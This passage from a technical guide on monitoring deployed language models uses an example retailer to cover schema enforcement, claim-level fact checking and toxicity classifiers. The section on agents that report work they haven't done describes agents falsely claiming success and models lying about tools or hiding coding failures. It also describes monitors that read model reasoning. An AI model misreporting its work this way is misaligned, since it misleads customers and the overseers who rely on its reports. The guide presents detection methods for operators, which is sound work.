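OpenAI's engine rejected most of the complicated schemas, but its output nearly always matched the ones it accepted. XGrammar accepted more schemas but enforced them less reliably. On a separate suite covering 45 categories of schema rules, XGrammar let invalid output through at least once in 38 categories, and Guidance did so in one. The open-source engines ran with a very small model, so their figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, and all the figures date from January 2025. An engine that can't enforce a rule must still either reject it or silently ignore it. An operator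 learns of a rejected schema on the first request, but can detect an ignored rule only by validating the output.

Current commercial services still don't enforce every schema rule. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation lists minimum and maximum values and text lengths among the rules its service cannot enforce. Anthropic's programming libraries move these rules into the field descriptions given to the model and, in some cases, check the finished response against the original schema. The service may also change the capitalization of a permitted value, with no error and a normal stop reason. If the retailer's schema allows "Store credit" and the model returns "Store Credit", a payment system that compares the text exactly will reject the refund.

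OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide advises developers to use schema enforcement rather than the older JSON mode, which ensures only that the text parses. It says there is "no need to validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses", but also warns that refusals and responses cut off by the token limit may not match the schema. The retailer should therefore keep running its validator on every response, which takes almost no compute.

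Enforcement can also prevent the model from calling tools. Some models begin a tool call with a special tag, and *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that an active JSON grammar can make that tag impossible to write. The assistant would then return valid JSON without looking up the order. This is another fault that shows up in the number of tool calls but not in the schema errors.

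### Valid form, wrong content

Recent models usually follow a schema even without enforcement. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a passage, a question and a schema, and asked for the answer as JSON. On 5,000 text passages, the median model produced schema-valid output 97.5% of the time, and GPT-5.4 reached 99.97%. At the retailer, the median model's 2.5% failure rate would mean 5,000 failures a day.

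The values inside the JSON were much less accurate. The best model got 83.0% of individual values right on text, 67.2% on text scanned from documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4 formatted its JSON almost perfectly but got every value right in only 48.6% of its responses on text. Singh and colleagues required exact matches, so "United States" counted as wrong where the answer was "American". Some of these errors would do no harm in a product. The researchers also work for a company whose model is in the ranking, though all 21 models did better on formatting than on values.

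Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding makes the content worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with fewer than two billion parameters on short puzzles. When Ray enforced a schema with room only for the answer, valid output rose from 61.5% to 100%, but correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. Outputs that were both valid and correct fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%, because many of the correct answers produced without enforcement were in broken JSON.

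Ray's calendar test is clearer, because all the output was valid with or without enforcement. One of the small models had to turn 200 requests into calendar entries, and enforcement cut its accuracy from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as a 180-minute entry for a 30-minute meeting, which a calendar would accept.

Geng and colleagues found the opposite with an eight-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the engine. Their schema had a field for reasoning before the answer. When Singh and colleagues turned on enforcement for three commercial models, the share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. Model size and room to reason probably explain much of the disagreement, though one of Ray's three small models improved. A retailer using a large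 hosted model has little reason to expect a loss like the one in the calendar test, but it can check by replaying the same conversations with and without enforcement.

Wrong values are also the main problem in tool calls. *Agent Seer* (2026) attributes 223 of 360 argument failures in generated test scenarios to inaccurate values, compared with 35 to format and 31 to type. According to *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), when a valid but wrong argument reached a tool, agents failed two-thirds of the tasks they would otherwise have solved, and they rarely repeated the call with the correct value.

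Code can catch some of these errors by comparing arguments with facts already in the trace. The retailer can check that the order number belongs to this customer and that the refund doesn't exceed what she paid. It can't use a rule to check whether a sentence about the returns policy is true.

### Counting first attempts and retries

When a response fails validation, many applications ask the model again and show the customer only the second answer. The operator then has two failure rates. In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) call the share of outputs valid on the first call "zero-retry success" and the share valid after any retries "final validity".

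Suppose 3,000 of the retailer's 200,000 daily responses (1.5%) fail on the first attempt. If retries fail independently of first attempts, 1.5% of them also fail, leaving 45 failures. But a retry often fails for the same reason as the first attempt. If 40% of the retries fail, 1,200 failures remain, about 27 times as many.

The difference comes from how unevenly failures are spread over requests. If *p* is the probability that a given request fails, the share that fails twice is the average of *p*², which equals the square of the average *p* plus the variance of *p*. Treating the failures in the example as independent assumes that this variance is zero. The 1,200 failures would arise if 7,500 of the day's requests each had a 40% chance of failing and the rest had none. Those 7,500 might all involve orders with more than ten items, and fixing that case would prevent more failures than another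 retry.

Retries may not help at all. In a pilot, Shapiro and colleagues tested six Python setups on 25 cases each. Three setups produced invalid outputs, in 20%, 20% and 40% of cases. Allowing retries raised their average number of calls per case to 1.6, 1.6 and 2.2 but did not increase the share of valid outputs. The averages are what would result if every failing case used four calls. The pilot was tiny and used an older model, but it shows why an operator should measure how often retries succeed before relying on them.

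A retry is more likely to succeed if something changes from the previous attempt. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) describes a process that rejects a bad tool call before it runs, uses the error to repair the arguments, and validates the result again, with a fixed limit on repairs per task. Retries won't help with the 180-minute meeting because it doesn't trigger one.

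The retailer needs both rates because a problem may show up clearly in only one of them. If a model update triples first-attempt failures to 9,000 and retries fail independently, only 405 remain after one retry. Few customers see an error, but 6,000 more wait for a second answer, which the retailer pays for. If first-attempt failures instead stay at 3,000 but the share that fail again rises from 40% to 80%, the number of customers with a broken response doubles to 2,400. The first-attempt rate often gives earlier warning, but the final rate is the natural one to count against an error budget, the number of failures an operator is prepared to tolerate.

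### The 2023 ChatGPT drift study

A change in format can also look like a loss of ability. In July 2023, many ChatGPT users believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had got worse. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared GPT-4's March and June versions and seemed to confirm this. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of directly executable responses fell from 52% to 10%.

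In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied within days that the test had not measured whether the code was correct. The test counted a response as executable only if it formed a complete program with nothing extra. The June version had begun to add text around its programs, so its responses failed even when a person could have copied out the code and run it.

Narayanan and Kapoor found a similar problem in the mathematics test, which asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, because all 500 were. When they added 500 numbers that were not prime, they found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime". Neither version was working out the answer, so the apparent collapse came from a change in the model's usual guess. They distinguished a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what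 it does in response to a particular prompt), and argued that the study showed only a change in behaviour.

They still considered the change a problem, because software built on GPT-4 could break when its behaviour shifted. A program that ran the model's responses unedited would have failed far more often in June. The retailer would have the same problem if its model began writing "Here is the refund request:" before the JSON. It can distinguish extra text from broken JSON by parsing each response twice, once as it arrived and once after removing any text outside the outermost brackets. If only the first success rate falls, the refund data is still there, and the retailer should try a better parser or a firmer format instruction before changing models.

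## Factual errors: checking claims against documents and the world

A response can be correctly formatted and in the right language but still state that a customer has 60 days to return headphones when the shop allows 30. To find that error, a checker has to compare the response with a record of the shop's return policy. The errors it can find depend on which record it uses.

| Question | What the checker compares the response with | A failure the other checks can miss |
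|---|---|---|
| Do the supplied documents support it? (groundedness) | The passages stored in the trace | The passages cover only shipping, and the model guesses the right return window |
| Is it true? | The current policy, or the wider world | The search component fetched last year's page, and the model faithfully repeats its 60 days |
| Did the system do what it reports? | The order and payment records | "I've refunded your headphones", when no refund exists |

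Engineers use "hallucination" for both unsupported and false statements, so a published hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows what the checker compared the answers with.

Groundedness is the easiest to check, because the trace already contains both the response and the passages. Checking it also helps diagnose errors, since a false answer that matches the passages suggests a problem in the help pages or the search index.

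The retailer can check answers for factual errors more easily than the operator of a general chatbot can, because it sets its own policies. It can keep a dated list of return windows, postage charges and warranty terms, and check answers against that. A web search would be a worse source, since it may turn up an old policy on a discount forum. The list needs dates because a checker that uses Monday's policy can wrongly flag an answer that was true on Friday.

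### From a response to a rate

Most responses mix true and false statements, so the usual method is to check one claim at a time. Suppose the assistant writes: "Good question! You can return opened headphones within 60 days if you have the receipt. Yours arrived on 3 March."

A language model first splits the response into short statements that make sense on their own. For example, a reply about returning headphones might become three statements: the shop accepts opened headphones with a receipt, the return window is 60 days, and this customer's order arrived on 3 March. Careless splitting introduces errors that weren't in the response. If the model drops the condition about the receipt, a true statement becomes false. If it leaves "yours" instead of writing "this customer's order", the checker can't tell which order to look up.

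The model then discards statements that can't be checked, such as greetings, opinions and general advice. This reduces the denominator of the error rate. If a response has ten statements, of which one is false and four are pleasantries, its error rate is 10% before the discard and 17% after it.

For each remaining claim, the software retrieves evidence from the policy list, the order record or the web. If it retrieves only the passages that the assistant saw, the result measures groundedness rather than factual accuracy. A judge reads the evidence and labels the claim true, false or undecided. The team needs a rule for counting undecided claims, because if a judge marks 90 claims true, 4 false and 6 undecided, the error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 10%.

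Finally, the software uses the labels to calculate either the share of claims that are false or the share of responses with at least one false claim. Many teams also separate major errors from minor ones. This process doesn't detect omissions. For example, "You can return them within 30 days" contains no false claim, even if the response leaves out that the customer pays the postage.

The procedure took its present form in *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which split model-written biographies into short facts and checked each fact against Wikipedia. In ChatGPT's biographies, 58% of the facts were correct. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAFE, in which a language model searches Google for evidence instead. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts, at roughly a twentieth of the cost. The researchers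 reviewed 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76.

Later work improved individual steps. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) presented Claimify, which extracts a claim only when it can determine with high confidence what the sentence means. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) trained one small model to extract and check all the claims in a single pass, which made scoring 6.6 times faster than an earlier multi-step method.

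OpenAI uses the same method with stronger models. For some of the tests in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its o3 model listed the factual claims in each response. Other copies of o3 with a web browser then marked the claims true, false or unsure in batches of ten. On these open-ended questions, GPT-5 Thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. Because o3 also graded its own answers, any bias in their favour would probably have narrowed that gap.

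### Cheaper detectors

Checking seven claims in each of the retailer's 200,000 daily responses would take 1.4 million checks a day. Operators look for detectors that need less compute and can screen all the traffic, and save full claim checking for a sample. Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen good response. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

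An entailment model takes a passage and a claim and estimates whether the passage supports the claim. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) trained one with only 770 million parameters that matched GPT-4's accuracy at about one four-hundredth of the cost. A model like this can run on every response. But it measures only groundedness, so it will mark the 60-day answer as supported if the passage comes from last year's help page.

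Another detector asks the model the same question several times, on the theory that invented details vary more than remembered ones. The software groups the answers by meaning and computes

H = −Σ_k *p_k* log *p_k*,

where *p_k* is the share of answers in group *k*. If ten answers all give 30 days, H is 0. If six give 30 days, three give 60 and one gives 14, H is about 0.90. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reported an average AUROC of 0.79 for this measure, against 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. Ten extra answers per question would multiply the retailer's model bill about elevenfold. The method also misses any error that the model makes every time, which includes most errors that come from an outdated help page.

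A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while writing. It adds almost no computation, because the model produces those numbers anyway. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to spot invented names, dates and citations in long answers. On Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, their probe reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for the repeated-answer method.

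Probes look like the best value of the three, but providers of hosted models don't normally give customers access to activations. A retailer that rents its model can run an entailment model on every answer and perhaps repeat a few high-stakes questions. All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the retailer should test a detector on its own traffic before trusting it.

### What OpenAI measured in ChatGPT

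Few companies publish how often their product makes false statements in ordinary use. OpenAI did so in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. A grading model with web access looked for major and minor factual errors in each response. OpenAI published these results, with browsing switched on:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
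| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 main, the fast version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The chart is titled "ChatGPT Production Traffic", but the models were answering prompts representative of real conversations. So the figures estimate what users would see and don't count the responses users actually received.

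To validate the grader, OpenAI asked people to judge claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch errors the people had missed. This is believable, because Wei and colleagues had found much the same with SAFE.

Even so, 75% agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If people marked 10% of claims false, a grader that marked every claim true would agree with them 90% of the time while catching no errors. OpenAI doesn't give the mix of true and false claims in its sample, so readers can't tell from the figure how many errors the grader misses or wrongly flags. People also judged only the extracted claims, so they didn't check any that the grader overlooked. An operator needs a gold set to estimate these mistakes and correct the rate for them. The comparison between models is more reliable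 than the rates themselves, provided the grader makes similar mistakes on each model's answers.

### Why the unit matters

GPT-5 Thinking's two error rates are surprisingly close. If a response contained seven claims and each had an independent 4.5% chance of being wrong, the share of responses with at least one error would be

1 − (1 − 0.045)^7 ≈ 0.28,

or 28%. The published figure is 4.8%.

Part of the gap arises because the claim rate includes minor errors, while the response rate counts only responses with a major one. Errors also cluster in some responses. If the assistant mistakes one headphone model for another, it may get the battery life, price and warranty wrong in a single answer, while other answers contain no errors.

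OpenAI's figures don't separate the two effects, but they limit how much clustering can explain. In 1,000 responses with 7,000 claims, 315 claims would be wrong. If all 315 were major errors, the 4.8% of responses with a major error, 48 in total, would contain between six and seven each. Unless those responses were unusually long, nearly every claim in them would be wrong. If major errors occurred independently, about 50 would produce the same 4.8%. Most of the errors were therefore probably minor.

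The error rate per response also depends on how many claims a model makes, since each claim is a chance to be wrong. GPT-5 main made about 6.5 claims per response, right or wrong, and GPT-4o about 7.8. If major errors were independent and GPT-5 main had been only as accurate per claim as GPT-4o, making fewer claims would still have cut the share of responses with a major error from 20.6% to about 17.5%, roughly a third of the drop to 11.6%.

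OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because each made more claims. For example, if a hypothetical model's claim error rate falls from 10% to 7.7% while its answers grow from 10 claims to 12.5, the share of responses with an error falls only from 65% to 63%.

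A model can also lower its error count by declining to answer. OpenAI tested models without web access on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The small model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. Its successor, GPT-5 Thinking mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer about half of the questions.

For a customer with a deadline, "I'm not sure" is usually better than a false date. But an assistant that sent everyone to the help pages would be nearly useless despite its low error rate. The retailer should therefore chart claims per response and the share of questions left unanswered alongside both error rates.

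### Later figures from OpenAI

In December 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 Thinking made errors in 30% fewer responses than GPT-5.1 Thinking on a set of ChatGPT queries. With search, the share of answers with errors fell from 8.8% to 6.1%. Without search, it fell from 12.7% to 12.0%, a reduction of only about 6%. Search helped more than the new model did, since adding it to GPT-5.1 cut the share from 12.7% to 8.8%. A retailer whose assistant misstates facts may likewise gain more from better retrieval than from a model upgrade.

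OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released with the launch, made the more modest claim that GPT-5.2 Thinking was on par with its predecessors or slightly better. It also reported a hallucination rate below 1% with browsing in each of five subject areas, including law, finance and current events.

The published error rates for a single model can change between reports. The news site Aigazine read the charts in the December card as showing that 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were incorrect and 7.3% of its responses had a major error. Four months earlier, OpenAI had reported 4.5% and 4.8%, respectively, for a model of the same name. If Aigazine read the charts correctly, the first rate fell by three-quarters while the second rose by half. A change in the prompts or the grader is a more likely cause than a change in the model. For example, a grader that splits answers into smaller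 claims counts more claims and usually finds a lower percentage of them incorrect.

In 2026, OpenAI's factuality tests focused on difficult cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, reports results on three sets of prompts: fact-heavy prompts, prompts from conversations in which users had reported an error, and medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rate was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. OpenAI warned that the results do not reflect how common errors are in production.

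OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed in September and used only conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI counted all errors and also checked whether Astra repeated the specific mistake the user had reported. It found that Astra did so significantly less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from October, again lists flagged cases as its hallucination test.

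The retailer can build a similar test from complaints, and checking for one known mistake is much easier than checking every claim. Both the old and the new version should answer each question again. The original answers were selected for being wrong, so any new version would look like an improvement if compared with them.

A single published rate can be unreliable even on launch day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra announcement. Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% at first, then 2%, then 4.2% again, and GPT-5.6 Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary with the exact version of the model, the surrounding software and the test run by a few percentage points, which is as large as Astra's 4.2% rate.

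Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, objected that the system card didn't even give the number of test items. With 200 items, a rate of 4.2% would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a drop to 2% could be due to chance. With 5,000 items, the standard error would be 0.3 points, and the same drop would need an explanation other than chance.

### Agents that report work they haven't done

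Documents and web searches can't show whether a claim such as "I've refunded your headphones" is true. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls such a claim a false success when the records contradict it. The study covers 9,876 recorded runs of tau2-bench, a simulation in which agents from eight model families handle airline, retail and telecom customers. A program compares the final state of the database with what the task required.

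The agents failed 1,730 runs. In 616 of them (36% of failures and 6% of all runs), the agent's last message reported success. In another 753, the agent said it couldn't finish or handed the customer over, and the remaining 361 were ambiguous. About one in ten retail and airline runs ended with a false report of success. The share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for a preview of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The Qwen model often reasoned that the action should have worked and didn't check whether it had.

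These counts may include some true claims of success. Advani sorted the failed runs by searching the last message for phrases such as "successfully" or "has been", and human labels agreed with the result in 91.5% of 200 cases. However, a run fails if any part of the final state is wrong, so an agent that did issue the refund but also changed the wrong address could count as a false success.

In a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents record "success" or "fail" in a database, which avoids the reliance on wording. Among 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agents recorded "success" in 76%. Those agents used much older models, and the figure excludes two agent designs that always record success.

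In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the device, only 3% of failures were false successes. Independent checking may well discourage false reports, but Advani cautions that with only one such domain, other explanations remain possible.

Judge models did badly at catching false success, where an agent claims to have finished a task that it failed. Advani gave five judge models the conversations under five different prompts, and the best combination of judge and prompt reached an AUROC of 0.64. Supplying the full task specification didn't raise that best score. When the judges had to tell false successes from failures the agent admitted, their AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.30, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, because they consistently rated the agent that admitted failure as less successful than the one that falsely claimed to have finished.

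Confident wording seems to be part of the reason. Hiding the last message raised the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best judge, from 0.58 to 0.64, but that gain is too small for wording to be the whole explanation. On AppWorld, the judges saw only the sequence of calls and no closing message. They still did little better than chance and tended to take a long series of actions as a sign of completion. The judges all date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may do better.

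A much simpler detector did better. It counts words and word pairs in the conversation and feeds the counts to a conventional classifier. This takes about a millisecond on an ordinary processor, compared with four seconds for a judge. When each method flagged 10% of runs for human review, the detector caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. Half of the detector's flags were false alarms.

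Suppose 10,000 of the retailer's daily conversations end with a claim of completed work, and 700 of those claims are false. Reviewers who read the 1,000 conversations the detector flagged would find about 500 of the 700 false claims. The retailer would have to train the detector on its own conversations first, because accuracy fell sharply when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, and vice versa. Labelling 50 to 100 examples of each kind restored most of the lost accuracy.

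The retailer can check refund claims against records instead of judging them from their wording. Whenever the assistant tells a customer that it has refunded an order, code can look in the trace for a refund call with the right order number and amount, then confirm the refund in the payment system, since a success code alone is weak evidence that the refund went through. Claims with no matching record go to a person, who can also issue the missing refund.

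In a sample of ChatGPT traffic from before the full launch of GPT-5.2 Thinking, OpenAI found the model deceptive 1.6% of the time, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI counted lying about tools, made-up citations and answers more confident than the model's reasoning as deception. It used monitors that read this reasoning, which many operators can't see.

The same model, GPT-5.2, did worse on a test with questions about a missing image. When the prompt required a strict format, such as a single integer, it answered anyway 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. With looser format rules, GPT-5.2 answered 54% of the time. If the retailer's schema has a field for the refund amount but none for "I couldn't find the order", it similarly encourages the model to invent an amount.

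Progress since then has been uneven. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra on coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports. In November, however, Owen (2026) relayed a New Stack report that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's own tests. Owen's article, *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, does not identify the model used for comparison. An operator that relaxes its checks because one version reported its work honestly may need them again after the next update.

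## Toxic and disallowed output: classifiers, context and severity

Whether a response is toxic depends on the operator's content policy and the rest of the conversation, so it cannot be checked against a record, as the existence of a refund can. For example, "Your driver is an idiot" is an insult if the assistant says it as its own opinion, but an accurate quotation if it is summarising a customer's complaint for the delivery team.

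### Turning a policy into labels

A rule such as "be respectful" is too vague because two reviewers will apply it differently. The retailer can make it usable by having reviewers record each response's category, whom it harms, whose words it contains and how severe it is.

| What the assistant writes | Category | Who is harmed | Whose words | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If you'd read the page, you wouldn't need to ask." | Insult | The customer | The model's | 1, rude |
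| "People from your country always send things back." | Hate | The customer and a group | The model's | 2, demeaning |
| "Post that review and we'll publish your address." | Threat | The customer | The model's | 3, dangerous |
| A product review containing a slur, repeated unasked | Hate | A group | A retrieved document's | 2, demeaning |
| "The customer wrote: 'Your driver is an idiot.'" | Insult | The driver | The customer's | 0, allowed |

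Ready-made category lists are only partly useful. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3 covers 14 hazard categories and Google's ShieldGemma covers four: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment. The retailer would probably have to add its own category for sarcasm towards customers.

The instructions to labellers also have to match the policy. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch at Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from the Google unit Jigsaw. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. Its labelling scheme accepted either condition alone, so the classifier was trained on a broader definition than the published one.

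Severity levels are hardest to apply at their boundaries. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card describes a monitor that grades misbehaviour by coding agents from 0 to 4, with people mainly reviewing levels 3 and 4. On 21 transcripts that staff had labelled level 3, the monitor assigned level 3 or higher in 97.6% of runs. On 63 borderline transcripts, it did so only 69% of the time, although it assigned level 2 or higher in 98.2%. Operators who send only the top levels to reviewers should therefore also send some cases from the level below.

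A published score can be misleading if the grader confuses the user's words with the model's, as apparently happened with OpenAI's difficult hate prompts. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on them, against 0.943 for GPT-5.4, so the failure rate seemed to have more than doubled, from 5.7% to 13.2%. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the low score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, which do not violate its policies. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the underlying rule, which lets models transform sensitive text that a user supplies, except sexual content involving minors.

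The retailer will have the same problem if its staff use the assistant to translate angry emails. Code can recognise an exact quotation by searching for the phrase in the customer's message, but this search won't find a translated phrase. The classifier or judge therefore needs the request and any retrieved documents as well as the response.

### From a score to a label

Many safeguard models are language models trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe". *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how software converts the model's raw scores for those two words into probabilities, using softmax at a temperature of 1 and ignoring every other word. If "unsafe" scores higher by 2, its probability is 0.88. The operator picks a threshold, say 0.7, and labels everything above it a violation. A lower threshold catches more violations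 but also flags more harmless responses. If the classifier controls a filter, each harmless response it flags becomes a false refusal.

A score of 0.88 looks like an 88% chance that the response breaks the policy. It is one only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that 88% of the responses with that score really are violations. Perspective's scores can't be read this way on ordinary traffic, because Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset that was half toxic and half not. Suppose a tool is perfectly calibrated on such a dataset, and toxic and harmless texts each look the same there as in the retailer's traffic. If a share π of the retailer's responses is toxic, a score *s* corresponds to a true probability of

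*s*π / (*s*π + (1 − *s*)(1 − π)).

If one response in 2,000 is toxic (π = 0.0005), a response that scores 0.9 has about a 0.45% chance of being toxic, or one in 220. Still, researchers have often turned Perspective's scores into labels with a cutoff such as 0.7, and Hartmann and colleagues note that many did not report their cutoff.

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. Labels are grouped into bands by the classifier's confidence, and the error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighted by the number of labels in each. If a classifier is 95% confident in 1,000 labels and 800 are right, the gap in that band is 15 percentage points. Liu and colleagues tested nine safeguard models on 12 datasets and found that the lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for users' prompts and 11.4% for models' responses. Most of the models were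 overconfident. Newer models do better, but *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that the confidence estimates of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest safeguard models at classification, were less reliable than its accuracy suggested.

Calibration is often easy to improve. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a calibration error of 4.3% for a safeguard model that outputs only a label. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single constant, cut the error to 1.5%. A version that reasoned before answering was much harder to adjust because 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When limited to flagging 1% of harmless content, it kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

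But good calibration alone doesn't make a classifier useful. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) points out that a model that predicts the base rate for every answer is perfectly calibrated but carries no information. At the retailer, that model would give every response a score of 0.0005, so its scores couldn't be used to distinguish threats from shipping updates.

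The retailer can find out what a score means by having people label a sample of its assistant's responses in each score band. If they read 200 responses scoring between 0.8 and 0.9 and find six violations, a response in that band has about a 3% chance of being a violation, even if the tool's documentation suggests otherwise. The retailer has to repeat the labeling when the tool or the assistant changes.

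### The tools in late 2026

For years, Perspective was the standard way to measure toxicity, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. It is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31 as Perspective's last day of service. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February and offers no direct help with migration.

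Hosted tools can change without their users knowing. Jigsaw retrained its toxicity classifier without publishing version numbers or change logs. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. An operator who saw that result on a dashboard could have mistaken the change in the classifier for a real drop in toxicity.

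The remaining tools fall into three groups, although some open safeguard models also accept a written policy.

| Kind of tool | Examples | What it returns | Main weakness for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Azure AI Content Safety | Scores from 0 to 1; severity from 0 to 7 | The model can change without the operator's knowledge |
| Open safeguard model | Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard | Safe or unsafe; Qwen3Guard adds "controversial" | The operator must run it, and its categories may not fit |
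| Policy-prompted judge | gpt-oss-safeguard, a general model such as GPT-5.1 | A label under the operator's own policy | Editing the policy prompt changes the measurement |

OpenAI's endpoint is free, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that its list of 13 categories is fixed and that OpenAI may replace the model without changing its name. The retailer can keep an open model unchanged for years. By running it alongside a hosted service on a fixed set of old responses, the retailer could see when the service's scores shift.

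*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) compares several of these tools across languages. The table gives a selection of its scores out of 100, where higher is better.

| Model | English | French | Arabic | Chinese | Average, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 89.4 | 86.5 | 91.1 | 82.7 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 81.1 | 76.1 | 80.8 | 73.3 | 78.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 86.3 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 80.4 | 84.7 |
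| WildGuard 7B | 82.2 | 82.9 | 78.0 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.9 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 72.0 | 75.2 |

The first two rows are the same model, with its "controversial" label counted as safe under "loose" and unsafe under "strict". That choice changes the average by eight points, about as much as choosing a different model would.

A single score can also hide which kind of mistake a tool makes. *SingGuard* (2026) reports precision, the share of flags that are right, separately from recall, the share of violations that the tool catches. In a multilingual test on toxic prompts, 97% of GPT-5.1's flags were right, but it caught only 45% of the toxic prompts. Llama Guard 3 caught 29%. Both caught a larger share of harmful model responses, which are mostly what the retailer needs to check. On two datasets of responses, GPT-5.1 caught 79% and 93% of the harmful ones, and Llama Guard 3 caught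 57% and 64%.

Measured toxicity rates are misleading to compare across languages when the classifier's recall differs between them. If English and Thai customers get toxic responses equally often, but the classifier catches 90% of the English ones and 30% of the Thai ones, the assistant will appear three times as toxic in English. The gap in recall can be extreme for local insults and taboos. On culturally specific prompts in seven Southeast Asian languages, *SEA-Guard* (2026) gives average scores of 2.4 for OpenAI's moderation service, 7.9 for Azure's and 44.5 for Qwen3Guard.

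Many multilingual tests probably make the tools look more accurate than they are, because good tests are scarce and researchers use translations instead. *AprielGuard* (2025), for example, translated its English tests by machine. A translated insult may be very different from what an angry customer in Jakarta would type.

There is less evidence on dialects, and most of it comes from Perspective and older academic classifiers, which flagged African-American English disproportionately often. Perspective also rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 but the same insult in English at 0.97. Newer tools may have narrowed these gaps, but the retailer should check with labelled examples from its own customers, since an average over languages won't reveal a problem with one dialect.

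### Hard prompts and ordinary traffic

The GPT-5.5 system card gives two estimates of how often the model produces harassment. On deliberately difficult prompts, the model scored 0.822, so 17.8% of its responses failed. When OpenAI replayed a broadly representative set of recent ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, about 0.056% of the new responses potentially violated the harassment policy. At 200,000 responses a day, the first rate would mean 35,600 failures and the second about 112 potential violations.

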